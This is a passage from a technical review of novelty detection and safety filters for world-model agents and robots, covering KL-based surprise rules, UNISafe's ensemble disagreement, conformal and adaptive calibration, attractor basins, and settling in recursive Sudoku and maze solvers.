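| Result | No alarm | Alarm |

For the novel step, the left side is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.90), or 2.16. The right side is the same in both columns because an open door and a closed door are equally easy to recognise. The agent has seen both many times, so a monitor that checked only whether z_t was familiar would flag neither step.

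### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the history normally helps to predict the next frame. Suppose an enemy in an ordinary game is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, so the prior is 0.5 for each. With the other numbers from the table, the rule's left-hand side is 0.595 and its right-hand side is 0.583, so the monitor raises a false alarm.

DreamerV2's z_t is less fragile than this, because it has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, and the rule sums their divergences. The predictable variables add a margin that can prevent a false alarm after an ordinary random event, but it can also hide a real change. If one variable behaves as in the novel step above and three others as in the normal step, the left side totals 2.31 and the right side 2.33, so there is no alarm. A change that affects only a few of the 32 variables could therefore go unnoticed.

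The right side can also be negative when the frame alone suggests the wrong answer. If the frame-only estimate gave the correct value a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.95, the right side would be −0.49. The left side is never negative, so the monitor would raise an alarm even if the history had predicted the step correctly. An ordinary frame that is ambiguous without its history could cause such an alarm.

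The rule has limited theoretical support. The study's appendix assumes a correctly specified model whose prior matches the posterior exactly, which makes the left side zero. The inequality then holds if the frame is informative on average. For an imperfect model, the right side can be above zero without exceeding the left. Zollicoffer and colleagues also acknowledge that KL divergence is not a true distance, so the inequality can fail without novelty. They call it a useful approximation and rely on evidence from training. Early in training, the rule flagged every frame of a small grid game. As the model improved, the average left side fell below the average right side and stayed there.

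Without the threshold, the user can no longer choose the false-alarm rate and has to accept whatever rate the model produces.

### Games, robots and three detectors

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents on unchanged games, altered the games, and recorded when the alarm went off. The agents did not learn from the altered games. The tests covered three groups of environments:

- MiniGrid, a small grid world where the agent needs a key to open a door. The changes included a broken door, a missing door, reversed controls and lava near the goal.
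- Four Atari games: Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo and SeaQuest. The changes included invisible cars, missing enemies and a disabled arm.
- Four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, seen through a camera: a pole balanced on a cart, a walker, a humanoid and a quadruped. The changes included longer limbs, image noise, more friction and stiffer joints.

They compared the KL rule with two detectors that need tuning. The first, which they call PP-MARE, decodes the prior and the posterior into images and measures the average pixel difference between them. The second, RIQN (Danesh and Fern, 2021), predicts each feature of the observation with an ensemble of five recurrent networks and accumulates the errors over time.

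The KL rule's false-alarm rate was 1% or less in every unchanged environment. The picture comparison reached 4% in Boxing and 3% in MiniGrid. RIQN's rate was 17% to 43% in the Atari games, 52% in MiniGrid and as high as 68% on the cart and pole. The paper doesn't specify whether these rates are shares of steps or of episodes. If they are shares of steps, even 1% would mean about five false alarms in a normal 500-step episode.

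In 9 of the 12 altered Atari games, the KL rule's average detection delay was less than one step. Its results on other changes were much worse. The table gives the average delay in steps for a selection, and the AUROC of the KL score:

| Change | KL rule | PP-MARE | RIQN | AUROC of KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars invisible | 0.01 or less | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.99 or more |
| Kangaroo: agent moved to another floor | 9.9 | 85.2 | 166.3 | 0.79 |
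| SeaQuest: gravity grows stronger | 45.8 | 24.1 | 157.3 | 0.95 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 | 0.71 |
| Walker: strong image noise | 1.5 | 21.1 | 2.1 | 0.91 |
| Walker: weak image noise | 17.6 | 50.9 | 2.7 | 0.57 |
| Cart and pole: much heavier pole | 49.2 | 43.7 | 5.8 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped: much stiffer joints | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 | 0.51 |

The AUROC column measures only the left side of the inequality, so it doesn't test the comparison with an empty history. For SeaQuest, the score separates normal from altered play well, but the alarm takes 46 steps to go off, possibly because the gravity changes gradually. For the quadruped, the score is no better than chance. Stiff joints change how the robot moves, but the previous few frames may still be enough to predict the next one.

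RIQN had a shorter delay than the KL rule in 12 of the 24 control tests, including five of the six with the cart and pole. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that these shorter delays come with more false alarms. A detector that often goes off during normal play will also, by chance, often go off soon after a change. They do not report how many altered episodes passed without an alarm.

RIQN may also be too weak a baseline for a paper published in 2025. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that a detector using only two simple statistics, an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data, was about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong existing methods. However, the KL rule ran about 500 times as fast as RIQN on Atari and 1,300 times as fast on the control tasks.

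The researchers also checked whether the agent's uncertainty about its actions could replace the score. This uncertainty was only weakly related to the divergence, whether or not the monitor had detected a novelty. A monitor based only on action probabilities could therefore miss changes that the world model fails to predict.

### When training leaves out ordinary views

A world model can fail to predict something that was always part of the game. In one MiniGrid test, the researchers disabled the goal and counted a step as novel only if the agent interacted with the fake goal. The KL rule classified 49% of steps correctly. One common false alarm came when the agent saw the back of the door, which had always been there. During training the agent had moved from left to right and had little reason to turn around.

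Accuracy rose to 91% when an agent was trained from both sides of the map, which is good evidence that poor exploration caused most of the errors. The reference data for such a monitor therefore depends on how the agent plays, because a skilled agent that always takes the best route gives its world model little data on the rest of the game.

The rule also depends on the type of world model. A transformer-based model needed an adapted version, which took 3 to 13 steps on average to detect changes in Freeway that the DreamerV2 version detected almost immediately. A diffusion model that generates pictures directly has no latent distributions to compare, so the researchers used the picture comparison instead.

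### Surprising steps and unfamiliar states

An agent can have a low surprise score even in unfamiliar territory. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) opened a sealed room in a maze after training. The room's walls looked like those in the rest of the maze, and the model predicted its frames with high confidence. With DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, the AUROC of the KL divergence was 0.24, far below chance, so the new room usually scored as less surprising than the familiar parts of the maze. On three other world models, the AUROC was between 0.27 and 0.52.

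Wen and colleagues, who were promoting a rival score, tested only the divergence, not the full rule with an empty history. Their method trains the network to output how much evidence supports each prediction. The doubt is 2/(2 + S), where S is the total evidence, so it is 0.01 for S = 198 and 0.5 for S = 2. A confident prediction can therefore still have high doubt. This score had an AUROC of 0.77 on DreamerV3 and 0.82 to 0.96 on the other models.

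Errors in imagined games can go undetected in a similar way. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran recurrent state-space models on their own predictions from unusual starting states. The imagined states drifted back to familiar regions and the disagreement within an ensemble of predictors fell, even as the predictions moved further from what the simulator would have done. They describe their evidence for the drift as qualitative. A monitor of visited regions would not flag these states, and the KL rule could not check them until a real frame arrived.

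The hidden state may also keep a record of earlier surprises. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) trained a linear classifier to predict whether the current divergence was above its median from h_t, the 256-unit hidden state of a small DreamerV3 model. The classifier's output mostly followed a count of recent surprising steps, in which the weight of each surprise fell by 5% per step. But it detected unfamiliar inputs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49, while the error in reconstructing the observation scored 0.996. The direction that carried the record was almost perpendicular to the 50 directions in which h_t varied most, so a monitor that kept only those 50 would have discarded it. The study's main test gave a clear result on only one of three tasks.

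A monitor could therefore score the step and the state separately. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) does something similar for robots, with one score for prediction error and another for how unusual the robot's estimated dynamics are. The second score might catch a case like the stiff-jointed quadruped, where each step looks normal but the way the body moves has changed.

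### Ignoring a sensor or retraining the agent

Later work uses surprise to choose the agent's response. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) gave simulated cars and robots several sensors and had DreamerV3 ignore those that raised the KL divergence. When sensors failed, these agents lost less performance than the alternatives, though at least one sensor always worked. Because the method treats surprising data as faulty, an agent might ignore the only camera that could see a real obstacle.

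For agents with a single sensor, the method returns to a fixed threshold. The model reconstructs each frame with an empty history, and the agent rejects the frame if the error is five standard deviations from its normal average. The agent then relies on its own predictions until an acceptable frame arrives, though these predictions can drift from reality.

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) used prediction error to trigger retraining. Their DreamerV3 agent predicted observations and rewards 15 steps ahead, and retraining began when the error was more than three standard deviations from the recent average. When moved from simulation to a real model car, the agent crashed at first, then drove steadily after about eight minutes of further learning. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues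 that detection protects a system only if a timely response is available, and eight minutes would be too slow for many faults.

Domberg and Schildbach also put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20% and the error for the car's rate of turn rose sharply, but the average error across all observations hardly changed. Averaging diluted the one relevant error, as summing 32 divergences can in the KL rule.

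## Robot safety filters that reject unfamiliar predicted states

Before each movement, a robot's controller can use a world model to predict where a proposed action would lead. If the predicted latent state looks dangerous, a safety filter replaces the action with a safer one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, a filter that monitors a recurrent world model. UNISafe treats unfamiliar predicted states as dangerous too, so it also replaces actions that would lead to them.

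### States from which failure is inevitable

UNISafe extends a filter from earlier in the same year, which Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built on top of a world model. A classifier gives each latent state s a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if a failure is visible, such as a fallen block. The filter has to act before that point, so it also computes a reachability value:

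V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(s′)}

Here s′ is the predicted latent state after action a. The maximum assumes the robot takes the best action, and the minimum keeps the worst margin along the way. For example, a tilting block might still have a margin of 0.6, but if even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2, the present value is −0.2. A negative value means the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. The latent state contains hundreds of numbers, too many for an exact solution, so the researchers approximated V with reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions. This also trained a fallback policy that picks the safest action.

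In one simulated test, which used a recurrent state-space model, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In an example run, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. In 50 runs, the filter cut failures from 36% to 20%, and the remaining runs all succeeded. In another test, a real arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. This test used a vision transformer that reads the last three frames and has no recurrent state. The filter reduced runs with a spill from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15.

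The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, while the predictor had never learned how they move. They acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict.

Seo and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car must avoid two regions, but the training runs never entered one of them. When the world model predicts a path into that region, the imagined car jumps to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is safe. A monitor that only checked whether the predicted state was familiar would not help, because the safe place is familiar, so UNISafe scores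 the transition between states.

### How disagreement becomes a departure score

All of UNISafe's experiments use a recurrent state-space model as the world model. Its latent state s combines a hidden state of 512 numbers with the stochastic state, totaling 1,536 numbers in the robot-arm tasks. After training the world model, Seo and colleagues froze it and trained an ensemble of five smaller, non-recurrent networks (ten for the car) to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. These networks started from different random weights but learned from the same data, so they tend to agree on familiar transitions and may differ on others.

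Each network predicts a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for every number in the latent state. The variance represents noise that more data would not remove. To separate this noise from a lack of knowledge, UNISafe uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

D(s, a) = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of their separate H values

H is the Rényi entropy of order 2, −ln ∫p(x)² dx, which grows as a distribution p spreads out. Averaging distributions that differ produces a wider one, so D rises with disagreement. Suppose two networks predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ and with means a distance Δ apart. The formula then simplifies to:

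D = −ln[(1 + e^(−Δ²/4σ²))/2]

With Δ = 4 and σ = 1, D is 0.68, close to its maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With Δ = 4 and σ = 4, D is only 0.12, because the two networks predict wide ranges of outcomes that mostly overlap. The variance of the two means is the same in both cases, so a score based on it would be the same for a noisy step and an unfamiliar one.

To compare scores, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 runs of the car that never entered the forbidden zone. They built a filter from each score and checked it against an exact solution, which is available for such a simple car:

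| Departure score | Unsafe states accepted as safe | Safe states recognised | Test runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the latent state alone | 43.8% | 99.3% | 64.0% |
| Density of state and action together | 12.3% | 98.1% | 76.9% |
| Variance of the ensemble's means | 2.8% | 88.8% | 93.8% |
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 4.9% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

In the paper's table, the first score's main error is accepting unsafe states, but the appendix describes it as rejecting safe ones. The error rate rises when the researchers loosen the threshold so that the filter accepts more states, which fits only the table's description.

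### Calibrating the cut-off

Seo and colleagues set UNISafe's threshold by conformal calibration, the same rank-based method used in the surgical-robot monitor. That monitor used each run's peak score. UNISafe instead allows a few high scores per run, because a single noisy estimate could otherwise push the threshold too high to detect unfamiliar transitions.

Suppose there are 99 held-out runs of 100 steps each, and we tolerate high scores on 5% of steps. Each run's score is then its 95th-lowest step score, which at most five steps exceed. If we choose an error rate of 10% for whole runs, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest run score, since ⌈0.90 × (99 + 1)⌉ = 90. If that score is 0.42, the filter treats any transition scoring above 0.42 as unfamiliar. A new run from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so its score has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the cut-off.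 There is therefore at least a 90% chance that no more than five of its steps score above 0.42.

This limit still allows alarms during normal runs, and it applies only to familiar data, so it doesn't measure the share of dangerous transitions the filter will catch. For its hardware test, UNISafe used only 30 calibration runs and set both error rates to 10%, which puts the cut-off at the 28th-lowest score.

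The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. In the car test, raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states accepted as safe from 5% to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states recognised as safe from 93% to 85%.

The calculation assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the held-out ones. The filter can break this assumption because it replaces actions, which takes the robot through recovery movements that the held-out runs may not contain. Cao and Bansal (2026) acknowledge this problem in *When World Models Lie* for their own filter, which uses a similar calibration. To restore the guarantee, a designer could collect new calibration runs with the filter switched on, but a new threshold would change the filter's behaviour again.

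### Treating unfamiliar steps as failures

UNISafe adds the disagreement u about the step just taken to the latent state, and changes the margin to:

min{ℓ(s), κ(ε − u)}

Here ε is the calibrated cut-off and κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the scene looks like a failure or if the step that led to it was unfamiliar. Suppose a robot is playing Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower, and that ε = 0.4 and κ = 1. If the robot pulls hard, the predicted scene has a margin of 0.9, but the disagreement is 0.7, so the new margin is −0.3. If it eases back, the margin is 0.6 and the disagreement is 0.1, so the new margin is 0.3.

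The reachability value then carries this information backwards in time. Suppose a familiar push leads to a position from which every further action is unfamiliar. That position has a negative value, so the filter blocks the push even though the push itself is familiar. A plain departure score would flag the problem one step later, when the robot had no familiar action left.

At run time, the filter replaces the proposed action with a fallback if the proposed action's disagreement exceeds ε, or if the value of the predicted next state is at or below a small safety margin. An extended version stops the robot if the fallback action is unfamiliar too. In a Jenga demonstration, this version kept working when the target block changed colour and stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images. The researchers do not report how often it stopped correctly or needlessly.

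The value function learns from imagined runs of up to 30 steps, and Berger and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement can miss the error that builds up over long runs. The next-step check is therefore probably more reliable than the long-range value. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty term and also trains against harmful disturbances to the predicted stochastic state.

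### Failures prevented and tasks left unfinished

In one test, a car had to avoid a round obstacle, and its model was trained on 1,000 expert runs and 50 random ones. The earlier latent filter accepted 30% of unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe accepted 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car pointed at the obstacle, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of runs, compared with 63% for the earlier filter. Over all of the roughly 10,000 possible starts, the earlier filter did slightly better, keeping the car safe in 98% of runs, compared with 97% for UNISafe.

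The advantage also disappeared when the training data covered more failures. With no random runs in the training data, UNISafe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) was 84%, while the earlier filter's was 50%, no better than chance. With 500 random runs, both reached 97%.

The larger simulated test used a robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three while keeping the top one on the stack. The world model learned from 3,000 runs, and the researchers tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

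| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe with variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The standard version of UNISafe reduced failures by 21 percentage points compared with no filter. Successes rose by 14 points and unfinished runs by 7. The average run grew from 61 to 96 steps. The paper doesn't report how many replaced actions would have been harmless, so the unfinished runs are the best available sign of excessive caution. The variance-based version prevented slightly more failures, but it intervened so often that fewer runs succeeded than with no filter.

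The increase in unfinished runs was larger with a different controller, which had learned by imitating 200 safe demonstrations. UNISafe reduced this controller's failures from 44% to 15% of runs, but unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%. The earlier filter raised failures to 51%. When the blocks also varied in size, weight and friction, the controller failed in 58% of runs without a filter and 31% with UNISafe.

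For the hardware test, the researchers trained on 720 runs of a real arm playing Jenga, then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the earlier filter but in only 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe also replaced more of the actions, about 19% compared with the earlier filter's 8%. The replays included no successful sequences, so the test didn't measure how often UNISafe would disrupt a safe one. In a separate demonstration, UNISafe let a human operator tilt and remove blocks carefully and intervened when the movements became erratic. The arrangement of the blocks was almost the same throughout.

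There is evidence that non-recurrent world models also go wrong mainly where data is scarce. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied a transformer trained on 200 simulated tasks and found that its false predictions were concentrated in situations the training data covered poorly. One of their warning signs resembles ensemble disagreement but needs only one network, which makes several predictions from different random noise. Fast-moving scenes raised all their warning signs, so they divided each one by the usual amount of movement in that task. Without such a correction, a safety filter with a threshold calibrated on slow movements could intervene needlessly during fast ones.

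### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

An ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal showed this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle. UNISafe computes the score from the current latent state and the proposed action, before the robot moves. If both look ordinary, the score can stay low even though the outcome will differ from those in training.

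A similar problem arises when the latent state omits something important. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe situation and an unsafe one can produce the same latent state, in which case the filter must treat them alike.

Cao and Bansal's filter uses the prediction error it observes after each step:

e_t = ‖s_t − ŝ_t‖

Here ŝ_t is the latent state predicted before the camera image arrives, and s_t is the estimate made using the image. The KL rule for game-playing agents makes much the same comparison, but Cao and Bansal use the error to adjust how cautious the filter is. They search a ball around the next predicted state, with a radius based on past errors, for the state with the lowest safety value. Suppose the safety value is 0.5 at the predicted state and falls by 1 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the filter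 intervenes at 0.15 or below. With a radius of 0.2, the lowest value is 0.3 and the proposed action goes ahead, but with a radius of 0.4, the lowest value is 0.1 and the filter intervenes.

Adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal calibration for changing conditions, sets the radius. It keeps a running error rate α_t and updates it after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

The term err_t is 1 if the latest prediction error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate, and λ controls the speed of adjustment. Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so α_t falls by 0.04 when an error exceeds the radius and rises by 0.01 when it doesn't. These changes cancel out when one error in five exceeds the radius. If three errors in a row exceed it, α_t falls from 0.20 to 0.08, and the radius moves from the 80th to the 92nd percentile of past errors. After five in a row,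 the radius reaches a fixed maximum, which the researchers calibrated on held-out runs, as with UNISafe's threshold.

The update does not depend on exchangeability. Over T steps, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius differs from the target by at most (0.8 + 0.05)/(0.05T), or 17/T. That is 17 percentage points over 100 steps, which take about seven seconds on the paper's robot. The fixed maximum weakens the bound further and brings back the exchangeability assumption. With the paper's hardware settings, there is at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 62% of steps in a 100-step run. This bound is too loose to offer much reassurance, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

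All of these used recurrent world models based on DreamerV3. On the slippery surface, the prediction error rose sharply and the new filter steered the car away in time. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) provided another baseline, which adapts the value at which the fallback policy takes over. In Cao and Bansal's test, that method's warning score stayed at zero for several steps after the car began to slip. The score compares two safety estimates derived from the same faulty world model, so they can match while both are wrong.

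In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With an ordinary world model, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other filters'. The researchers then changed the model's time step or delayed the camera images. After these changes, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified states as unfamiliar and stalled. The new filter had the highest success rate, though it also left more runs unfinished than before.

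Cao and Bansal compared four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Half the runs replayed throws that had failed. Under familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of these throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many. When the images were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old, the best rival rescued only half as many as the new filter. Cao and Bansal suspect that UNISafe's ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction because old images still look ordinary.

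Their filter has to observe an error before it can become more cautious, so it may react too late if the first wrong prediction leads straight to an accident. To reduce this risk, it starts each run with the maximum radius. Errors can also rise for harmless reasons. In one run, the tomato bounced as the arm picked up the dustpan, and the score jumped. The search for the worst state raised computing time from about 17 to 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 milliseconds available.

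### Detecting and correcting impossible predictions

In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) try to recognise a wrong prediction without waiting for the next image. They train a network on real transitions. Given the present latent state and a noisy copy of the next one, it estimates how to move the noisy copy to make it more plausible. This works like the denoising autoencoder on the Text8 language model, except that the result depends on the present state. The departure score is the squared length of the suggested movement.

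MEND could in principle catch the imagined car that jumps out of a forbidden region, because the car cannot make that move in a single step. It would probably miss the error on the slippery surface, where the model predicts a normal but incorrect movement.

The experiments used a frozen vision-transformer world model and two simulated navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. The predictor reads one past frame in Wall and three in PointMaze. It carries no recurrent state, so the results do not show how the method would work on a recurrent network. The researchers counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median. MEND's AUROC was 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple Gaussian model of valid states. The researchers report no false-alarm rate. Giving the network the action as well did not improve detection.

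Because the latent state is a grid of image patches, MEND can also show which parts of the predicted scene look wrong. It located errors better on PointMaze, where they were concentrated in a few patches, even though it was worse there at detecting whether a prediction was wrong.

The suggested movement can also correct the prediction. A single correction reduced the average error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze, and improved at least 98% of predictions. In longer imagined runs on Wall, with a correction at every step, the reduction fell from 8.2% at the first step to 3.5% at the ninth. Some wrong predictions are states that the robot could really have reached, which MEND cannot distinguish from the true state. Alrasheed and colleagues did not connect MEND to a robot's controller, so it is unknown whether such small corrections would prevent any failures.

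## Attractor basins and whether a settled state is a correct one

A disturbance that pushes the hidden state into another attractor's basin can leave it looking normal but wrong. The smallest network that shows it has one unit and no input:

h_{t+1} = tanh(2h_t)

This unit has two stable states, 0.9575 and −0.9575, so it can store one bit. It can also rest at 0, but only if nothing disturbs it, because each step roughly doubles a small deviation from 0. Near ±0.9575, each step shrinks a small disturbance to about a sixth of its size. Every positive state therefore ends at 0.9575 and every negative one at −0.9575, which makes 0 the boundary between the two basins.

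Suppose the unit stores 0.9575. A push of −0.9 leaves it at 0.0575, from which it returns. A push of −1.0 leaves it at −0.0425, on the other side of the boundary. If normal runs use both stable states, a simple departure score is the distance to the nearer one:

| Steps after the push | State, push of −0.9 | Score | State, push of −1.0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.90 | −0.043 | 0.92 |
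| 2 | 0.225 | 0.73 | −0.168 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.27 | −0.570 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.943 | 0.01 | −0.926 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.957 | 0.00 | −0.957 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.1, both pushes raise an alarm for five or six steps. The score barely distinguishes the harmless push from the harmful one, and it then falls below the threshold in both cases, even though the second push has flipped the memory. If the boundary were known, a monitor would only need to check the sign of the state.

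### How the input moves the boundary

Attractors and basins are defined for a fixed input, so they move when the input changes. Adding an input to the example gives h_{t+1} = tanh(2h_t + x_t). With a constant input of 0.3, the stable states are 0.978 and −0.908, and the boundary between their basins is at −0.311. A push of −1.0 from the upper state now leaves the unit at −0.022, which is still in the upper basin, so the unit returns to 0.978 and keeps its memory.

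When the input is above about 0.53, the lower attractor disappears and every state moves towards the upper one. This lets the network store a new value. Starting from −0.9575, an input of 1 moves the state to −0.72, then −0.42, then 0.16. If the input stops after two steps, the state falls back to −0.9575, but if it stops after three, the state continues to the upper attractor and stays there.

Ordinary inputs also have to change the memory, so crossing into another basin is not necessarily a fault. A basin monitor therefore needs independent evidence of whether the memory should have changed.

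### Tracing a boundary in a larger network

With more units, the boundary becomes a surface, and its shape depends on saddles. A saddle is a resting state that attracts the network's state along some directions and repels it along others, like a mountain pass between two valleys. The states that lead exactly to the saddle form its stable manifold, which can separate one basin from the next.

Eisenmann and colleagues trace this surface in networks that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay positive, the update is linear, so the state space divides into linear regions. The method works outwards from the saddle:

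1. An earlier algorithm locates the saddle.
2. In the saddle's own region, the directions along which states approach it give a flat piece of the boundary exactly.
3. The program places sample points on this piece and runs the network backwards until they enter neighbouring regions.
4. It fits a flat or curved piece to the points in each new region, then repeats the process from there.

Running backwards works only if each state has a single predecessor. An extra penalty during training encouraged this, and applying it to 1% of the regions was almost enough.

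One of their networks had 15 units, six of them with a ReLU, and learned to choose between two options. Each choice had its own attractor, and the computed boundary ran between them. The researchers checked each boundary by measuring how closely points on it approached the saddle compared with random points, with 1 as a perfect score. The decision network scored about 0.95, and a 25-unit network trained on recordings from a nerve cell scored about 0.76.

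The method also gives the distance from an attractor to the boundary, which is the smallest push that could carry the state across. In the decision network, the two choices were 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so neither was much easier to disturb than the other. In the nerve-cell network, the resting state was 1.2 from the boundary, while the cycle that produces spikes was 2.3 away at its lowest point. A monitor could use this distance as a safety margin, which an ordinary departure score does not provide.

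Scale is a problem, because the number of linear regions can double with each ReLU unit. Six units give at most 64 regions, but 30 can give more than a billion. Eisenmann and colleagues expect much slower growth if the search covers only regions that the data reach. The pieces also fail to capture a boundary that folds into a fractal, and if the first step doesn't find a saddle, the method misses that saddle's boundary. The equations have no changing input, so a monitor would need a separate boundary for each input. LSTMs use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

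The researchers did not build an alarm, and none of the other work discussed here tests one based on a computed basin boundary. A monitor could avoid computing the boundary by copying the current state, holding the input fixed, and running the copy until it settles. In the one-unit example, this takes about eight extra steps for a state near the boundary. In a large network, running the copy at every step could be too slow.

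### Basins missing from the training data

Some monitors rely on a second network that has learned how a system normally behaves. If the system has several basins and the training data come from only one, the second network will probably be wrong about the others. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves that general-purpose networks usually cannot learn the behaviour of a basin they have never seen, unless their design includes suitable knowledge of the system. The main kinds of reconstruction method also failed to learn it in the paper's experiments.

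One measure of error is the share of starting points from which the learned model ends up with the wrong long-term behaviour. If a model misses one attractor, this error grows in proportion to the volume of that attractor's basin. For example, if the missing basin contains 30% of the starting points and the model is right about the rest, the error is 30%. An ordinary test on data from the familiar basin would not reveal this error.

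Unfamiliar states in a familiar basin are less of a problem. Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network only on the attractor of the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection with a single chaotic attractor, and the network reproduced the structure around the attractor quite well. A monitor's predictions may therefore remain useful after a small departure and then fail when the system crosses into a new basin. Predictions failed in the UNISafe tests when the simulated car entered a region missing from its training data.

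### Networks that repeat one computation

Recursive reasoning models repeatedly apply one block of layers to a latent state, which serves as the hidden state. Each step is another round of computation on the same input, such as a Sudoku puzzle. These models are a good test of basin monitoring because attractors are defined for a fixed input, and because researchers can check every answer.

The latent state may settle at a fixed point, repeat a cycle, or keep wandering. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reviews reports of all three and describes it as unclear whether the motion helps the computation or is a leftover effect that fades slowly.

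In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models on 1,000 hard Sudokus. The models normally stop after 16 rounds, but the researchers let them continue to 512. The share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for one model and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the other. An alarm triggered by states still moving at round 16 would therefore have flagged many computations that were merely unfinished.

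In the first model, the state usually settled soon after reaching the solution. The model solved 875 puzzles. On 859 of them it never lost the solution after reaching it, and on the other 16 it lost the solution but recovered it by round 512. For the median puzzle among the 125 unsolved, the state kept moving strongly.

The model's latent state often changed sharply at the step that solved the puzzle. The state has two parts, one of which holds the current answer. For puzzles solved after round 16, the median change in this part jumped from 24% of its size to 88% at the solving step. In 99.3% of these puzzles, the change at that step was the largest so far. A movement score that treated every large jump as a fault would therefore raise an alarm just as the model found the answer.

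Krishna and colleagues also found that a settled state can be stable along its own path but not in every direction. At round 512, a small disturbance along the path typically shrank to about 30% of its size or less in one round, while one in the worst direction grew about 27-fold. In the first model, later rounds absorbed this growth within 16 rounds. In the second, it lasted longer. Measuring only how fast the state moves would miss this sensitivity.

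### When settling predicts a correct answer

Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, measured how often settled states give correct answers. They counted a state as settled if its relative change stayed below 5% throughout the last 64 rounds. They also checked whether the answer stayed the same over those rounds.

In a published model called EqR, 14.7% of the states on a maze task had not settled. Suppose a monitor raised an alarm on each of these. The reported percentages imply the following counts for 1,000 mazes:

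| | Alarm: still moving | No alarm: settled |
|---|---|---|
| Same correct answer throughout | 24 | 840 |
| Wrong or changing answer | 123 | 13 |

The monitor would detect about 90% of the problems, with false alarms on about 3% of the runs whose answers were correct throughout. The result was even clearer on Sudoku, where every settled state gave a correct answer and only 3.6% of the moving states kept a correct answer throughout. Inui and colleagues did not propose this alarm, but their results are good evidence that it could work for that model on familiar puzzles.

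However, the relationship almost vanished when they trained the model differently. EqR reads its answer from the last state. Their own method averages the outputs from all the states along the trajectory, so the answer can settle while the state keeps moving. They trained both versions from scratch with the same smaller latent state:

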